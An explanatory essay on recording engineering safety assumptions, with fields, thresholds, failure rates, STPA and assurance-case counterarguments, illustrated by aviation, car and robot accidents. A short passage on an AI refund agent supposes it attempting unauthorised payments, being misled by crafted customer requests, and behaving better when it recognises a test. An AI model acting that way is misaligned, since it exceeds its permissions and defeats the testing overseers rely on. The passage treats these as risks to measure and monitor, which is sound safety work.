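To check an assumption such as "the test is isolated" or "pilots will respond promptly", people need to know what would count as a violation. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) recommends recording how and when someone will check each safety assumption, what to do if it is false, and who is responsible. Failures of cars, aircraft, robots and software suggest several more things to write down.

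### What an entry should contain

| Field | What to write | Failure that shows the need |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | A measurable claim with a threshold | 737 MAX: pilots would "readily" recognise a fault |
| Conditions | Where, when and for which version it applies | Ariane 5: a velocity limit that was true only of Ariane 4 |
| Evidence | Tests or data, and how they differ from real use | 737 MAX: simulator tests without the alarms |
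| Expected rate | How often it will be false | Boeing 787: more battery failures than predicted |
| Harm | What happens if it is false, and which safeguards fail with it | San Francisco: a wrong point of impact led to the dragging |
| Detection | Whether a person or monitor can notice in time | Tempe: nothing alerted the operator when she looked away |
| Fallback | What happens after a violation | American Airlines 903: a reset blanked the displays |
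| Owner | Who must keep it true and can stop operation | Überlingen: nobody checked the pilots' training |
| Expiry | Changes that cancel the entry | MCAS: Boeing removed a trigger condition |
| Deliberate violation | Who could make it false on purpose, and how | KRACK: an attacker blocked a message |

Leveson's documentation of TCAS, the collision avoidance system, contains good examples of thresholds. TCAS must handle aircraft approaching each other at up to 1,200 knots, because its designers assumed that each flies at no more than 600. They also assumed that traffic would not exceed 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile, or about 24 within five nautical miles. An aviation authority can compare both limits with radar records. Their assumption that the other aircraft will not make "an abrupt maneuver" is harder to check because it sets no numerical limit. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis*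 (2024), which advises aircraft manufacturers, now puts more emphasis on documenting pilots' response times, following a 2020 instruction from Congress.

The expected rate is the most contested field. Engineers predicted one battery failure in 10 million flight hours for the Boeing 787, but two occurred in the first 52,000 hours, about 385 times the predicted rate. Leveson cites this as a reason to avoid numerical likelihoods and ask only whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime. She argues that engineers too often dismiss a hazard because of a probability that has no scientific basis.

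That is a good argument against using a rate to remove an entry from the list, but a stated rate is useful because experience can contradict it. If the 787 prediction had been right, the chance of two failures so early would have been about 1 in 74,000. European rules for large aircraft use both approaches. According to Sassofia (2024), an aviation training firm, catastrophic failures must average no more than one per billion flight hours, but designers must also assume that any single component can fail on any flight, however unlikely the failure. Where nobody has data, the entry should give the rate as "unknown".

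A fallback can be worse than the original problem. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a major upset. Rushby recounts that the aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second. The display system treated this rate as implausible and reset, so the pilots lost their instruments during the recovery. The reset relied on the assumption that a real aircraft never rolls that fast, and that assumption needed its own entry.

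The Überlingen collision shows why each recorded assumption needs someone responsible for checking it. TCAS depended on airlines training their crews to follow it even when a controller disagreed. Leveson writes that the airline had not done this for a long time, and that apparently either nobody was assigned to check or whoever was assigned was not doing it.

An assumption should state when it expires, because a change elsewhere can make a reasonable assumption dangerous. Rushby explains on the SRI International page that Boeing first designed MCAS to act only when both the angle of attack and the g-force passed a limit. Boeing later removed the g-force condition so that MCAS would act in milder manoeuvres, and one faulty sensor could then trigger it in routine flight. Any assumption about how rarely MCAS would act by mistake should have expired with that change.

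*The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) describes a similar problem in cars. Engineers who assess a conventional car may assume that the driver will press the brake pedal harder if the power assistance fails. Removing the driver makes that assumption false, but the company that adds the self-driving system may never have seen it.

### Rewriting "perception is accurate"

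The assumption "perception is accurate" has no threshold, conditions or rate, so no event clearly contradicts it. The entry below replaces it for the car in the stopping example, which drives at up to 15 m/s and stops within 26.25 m of receiving an obstacle report. The rates in the entry are invented for illustration.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statement | When a pedestrian ahead comes within 30 m, the perception software reports their position to within 0.5 m in no more than 0.2 s, and keeps reporting it until the car has stopped or passed. It fails to do this for at most 1 pedestrian in 1,000,000 by day and 1 in 100,000 at night. |
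| Conditions | Daylight or working street lights, no fog or heavy rain. The person is in view at 30 m and at least 0.8 m tall. Includes people away from crosswalks and people pushing bicycles. |
| Evidence | 3 million encounters by day and 300,000 at night without a failure. Reviewers looked for missed people in recordings from separate sensors. |
| Expected rate | 28 failures per million hours of driving |
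| Harm | The car may hit someone at up to 15 m/s. About 1 failure in 1,000 is fatal. Automatic emergency braking uses the same cameras, so it may fail too. |
| Detection | Radar can reveal some missed people. Otherwise there may be no sign until it is too late. |
| Fallback | If radar and cameras disagree about an object ahead, slow to 5 m/s until they agree. |
| Owner | The head of perception safety, who can suspend night driving |
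| Expiry | New perception software, a new or moved sensor, a new city, or a speed limit above 15 m/s |
| Deliberate violation | Possible. Someone could cover a camera or dazzle it with a bright light. |

The time limit comes from the proof. The car covers 3 m in 0.2 s, which brings its stopping distance to 29.25 m. It stops 0.75 m short of the person, which leaves room for a position error of 0.5 m.

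The number of test encounters comes from a rule of thumb. If something never happens in *n* independent trials, its true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence. Three million encounters without the event are therefore enough to support a rate below about one in a million, provided they resemble the encounters the car will have in use.

The expected rate assumes that the car meets ten pedestrians an hour and does a fifth of its driving at night:

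10 × (0.8 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.2 × 1/100,000) = 0.000028 failures per hour

If one failure in 1,000 is fatal, the entry allows 2.8 deaths per 100 million hours. Rushby suggests a target of about ten fatal accidents per 100 million hours for self-driving cars, roughly half the rate for human drivers in the United States. Failures of this one assumption would account for more than a quarter of that target.

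The figure of one death per 1,000 failures needs particular scrutiny because it depends on which pedestrians the software misses. Most pedestrians are on the pavement, where missing them does no harm. But if the software mostly misses people crossing the road, like the pedestrian the Uber car killed in Tempe, a much larger share of its failures will be fatal.

The AI claim "the test environment resembles use" is just as vague, because it does not specify which resemblance matters. For an AI agent that handles refund requests, the developers could write instead that the agent attempts an unauthorised payment in at most 2 of every 10,000 real requests, twice the limit it met in tests. This assumption would apply to one version of the agent, a fixed set of tools, and refunds below £500. Reviewers could then check 15,000 randomly chosen requests from a limited release. If they found no unauthorised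 attempt, that would support the figure with 95 per cent confidence.

The payment system could detect most such attempts by comparing each refund with the original purchase, and refer any mismatch to a person. A named finance manager would be responsible for the entry, which would expire when a new model, tool or group of customers was introduced. Customers could deliberately make the assumption false by writing requests that mislead the agent. The assumption could also be false if the agent can recognise a test and behaves better in tests than in use.

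### Adding up the rates

If harm is impossible while every assumption holds, then any harm requires at least one of them to be false. The probability of harm therefore cannot exceed the sum of the probabilities that each one fails:

P(harm) ≤ P(A1 is false) + ... + P(An is false)

This limit does not require the assumptions to be independent. If two of them fail together, the sum counts that event twice, which can make the limit too high but never too low.

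If a system relies on twenty assumptions that each fail once in 10,000 hours, it could fail up to twice in 1,000 hours. That is two million times the aircraft target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. To meet that target by this calculation, each assumption could fail at most once in 20 billion hours.

Rushby explains the aircraft target by the total flying time of all aircraft of one type, about a billion hours, during which no catastrophic failure should occur. The International Federation of Airworthiness reaches the same figure by dividing an overall limit among failure conditions. If all systems together may cause at most one accident in 10 million hours, and 100 different failure conditions could cause one, each condition may cause at most one accident in a billion hours.

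The simple sum is often far too pessimistic, because most violations do no harm. Weighting each term by the chance of harm gives a tighter limit:

P(harm) ≤ P(A1 is false) × P(harm if A1 is false) + ... + P(An is false) × P(harm if An is false)

If one violation in 1,000 leads to harm, the limit for the twenty assumptions falls to 2 per million hours. The weights also show which assumptions deserve the most effort. If violations of one assumption lead to harm one time in ten, and violations of each of the others one time in 100,000, the first contributes 10 harmful events per million hours, while the other nineteen together contribute about 0.02.

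Safeguards reduce these weights, but not if they depend on the assumption that has failed. As with the separate sensing subsystems in RSS, a shared cause can cancel most of the benefit of redundancy. If three safeguards need the same power supply, and it fails one time in 10,000, they will all fail together at least that often, however reliable each one is. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes such a case on the Boeing 787. The aircraft had valves to direct smoke away from the cabin if a battery failed, but the battery fault also shut down the unit that powered the valves' control system. The harm field should therefore list every safeguard that relies on the assumption.

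### Assumptions that someone can break on purpose

Failure rates from normal operation do not apply to attacks. Aircraft safety assessments consider outside events such as gusts, icing and bird strikes, but Sassofia (2023) notes that the term "event" does not cover sabotage. An assumption that fails by accident once in 10,000 hours may fail on the first attempt if an attacker chooses the moment. For example, a KRACK attacker can block the last message of a Wi-Fi handshake every time, even though a device may lose that message only occasionally in normal use.

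An attacker who knows which assumptions independent safeguards rest on can also defeat those safeguards together by violating all the assumptions. The entry should therefore record what an attack would require, such as physical access or a stolen password, and who might want to carry it out, rather than a rate.

People also violate assumptions deliberately without meaning harm. Wanda Holbrook probably climbed over the wall between two robot zones because it was the quickest way to clear a fault. When a safeguard slows a routine job, designers should expect workers to bypass it and should estimate how often they will.

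### Finding assumptions that nobody has listed

The method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook is called STPA, for System-Theoretic Process Analysis. It examines the loops in which people or computers give commands and receive feedback:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them.
2. Draw the controllers, both human and automated, with their commands and feedback.
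3. For each command, ask whether it would be unsafe to omit it, to give it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. Work out how each unsafe command could happen, including what false information the controller might have.

Thomas (2024) applies this to a lander like Mars Polar Lander. Asking how the computer could switch off the thrusters in the air identifies a false touchdown signal as a possible cause, and so reveals the assumption that a touchdown signal always means the lander has touched down.

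STPA can also reveal assumptions that a safeguard creates. TCAS lets pilots turn off its instructions to climb or descend to avoid distraction during take-off. In Leveson's analysis, this option is safe only if pilots limit its use to a few specific situations, and an airline can check whether they do.

Leveson and Thomas report that STPA found every accident scenario that older methods found, and many more. Supporters of STPA presented at least some of these comparisons at their own workshops, so the results deserve some caution. Leveson also describes more concrete evidence from a trial at a drinking-water plant, where an extended version of STPA identified 43 warning signs. The staff already used only six of the 43, and the plant adopted 14. The method was clearly useful there, but the trial could not show how many signs it had missed.

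The analyst still has to think of the relevant surroundings. Leveson and Thomas describe rental cars in Washington State with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. On a ferry, every parked car moves with its engine off, so the rental cars disabled themselves and had to be towed ashore. An STPA diagram would have revealed the problem only if someone had included a ferry in it. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, presents a more formal version of STPA's last step, partly to help reviewers find gaps.

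Another way to find assumptions is to argue against the assurance case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of counterargument, or "defeater". Against the claim that a road always allows braking at 6 m/s², they might be:

- **Rebutting:** the claim is false, because a bridge on the route ices over.
- **Undermining:** the evidence is unreliable, because the instrument that measured the grip was faulty.
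- **Undercutting:** the conclusion does not follow, because the engineers took every measurement in summer.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends searching for such counterarguments systematically and recording the answers. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies this to the most advanced AI systems with a strict rule: until the team has refuted a counterargument or accepted it as a remaining doubt, the affected claim and every claim that depends on it are unsupported.

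Counterarguments can be as vague as assumptions. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) found that several counterarguments in the literature amounted to "Unless it doesn't work." The paper's format requires details such as the trigger, the affected component and the remaining risk. In its example, a safety argument for a drone was based on using several sensors to make detection more reliable. In glare or partial cloud the sensors disagreed, and the drone alternated between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. This happened in 15 of 100 test missions. The argument depended on an unstated assumption that sensor noise is the same in every environment.

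With a formal proof, an engineer can search more mechanically by weakening one assumption at a time until the proof fails. The proof for the stopping car assumes braking of at least 6 m/s² and a warning at 30 m. It still holds at 5.1 m/s², when the car stops after about 29.6 m, but fails at 5 m/s². With the original braking, a warning at 27 m is also enough. However, the proof fails if braking is reduced to 5.1 m/s² and the warning comes at 27 m.

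An engineer can check whether a proof depends on an assumption by weakening the assumption until the proof fails. If the proof never fails, something is wrong. A proof that a car stops in time even with no brakes must depend on something else, such as an unlisted speed limit or two assumptions that contradict each other. This method cannot find an assumption built into the model itself. If the model contains only level roads, for example, the engineer has to add hills before the proof can fail on one.

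Powell (2004), in *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, points out that a weaker assumption is true at least as often as a stronger one, but does not necessarily make the system more dependable. To survive one faulty computer, a system needs two computers if faulty ones are assumed to always go silent, but four under the weaker assumption that they may send false data. The extra computers also bring more faults.

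In Powell's example, each computer fails once in five years on average, and the mission lasts ten hours. A rough calculation suggests that the pair is about six times as reliable as the group of four if faulty computers always go silent, but less reliable if more than about one fault in 1,750 produces false data instead. Choosing between the two designs therefore requires an estimate of how often the stronger assumption is false.

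### Incomplete lists and unread ones

No team is likely to think of every case in advance, so any list of assumptions will probably be incomplete. Rushby mentions a set of scenarios in which 26 cases covered half of all pedestrian accidents, while the other half required 5,287. The sum of the rates is an upper limit only on the harm from assumptions on the list.

This is also a reason to plan for unlisted failures. Fisher (2023) argues in *Our assumptions will very likely be wrong; the unexpected will probably occur* that engineers must verify what an autonomous system does in situations nobody foresaw. For instance, a robot could stop whenever its sensors detect something it cannot identify, so the list would not need a separate entry for each possible object. Incidents also give a rough measure of what is missing. If four of a machine's last ten incidents had unlisted causes, the list probably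 omits a large part of the risk.

The full list can be long if each person sees only the entries they have to act on, with the largest contributions to the weighted sum first. This answers the other objection, that people will not read a long list. Before it lost the space shuttle Columbia, NASA was collecting 600 safety metrics a month, and according to Leveson none of them helped to predict the accident. A later analysis of the shuttle programme's safety organisation listed 250 risks, but most did not need continual monitoring because a design change or a planned response could deal with them.

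Even when the entries are ranked, a company can leave out the most important ones. Gohar and colleagues warn that people may list minor problems and omit serious ones to make a safety case look stronger. The weighted sum is a partial check because it is supposed to be an upper limit. If a machine's rate of harm is consistently above this limit, the list is missing something or some of its rates are too low.
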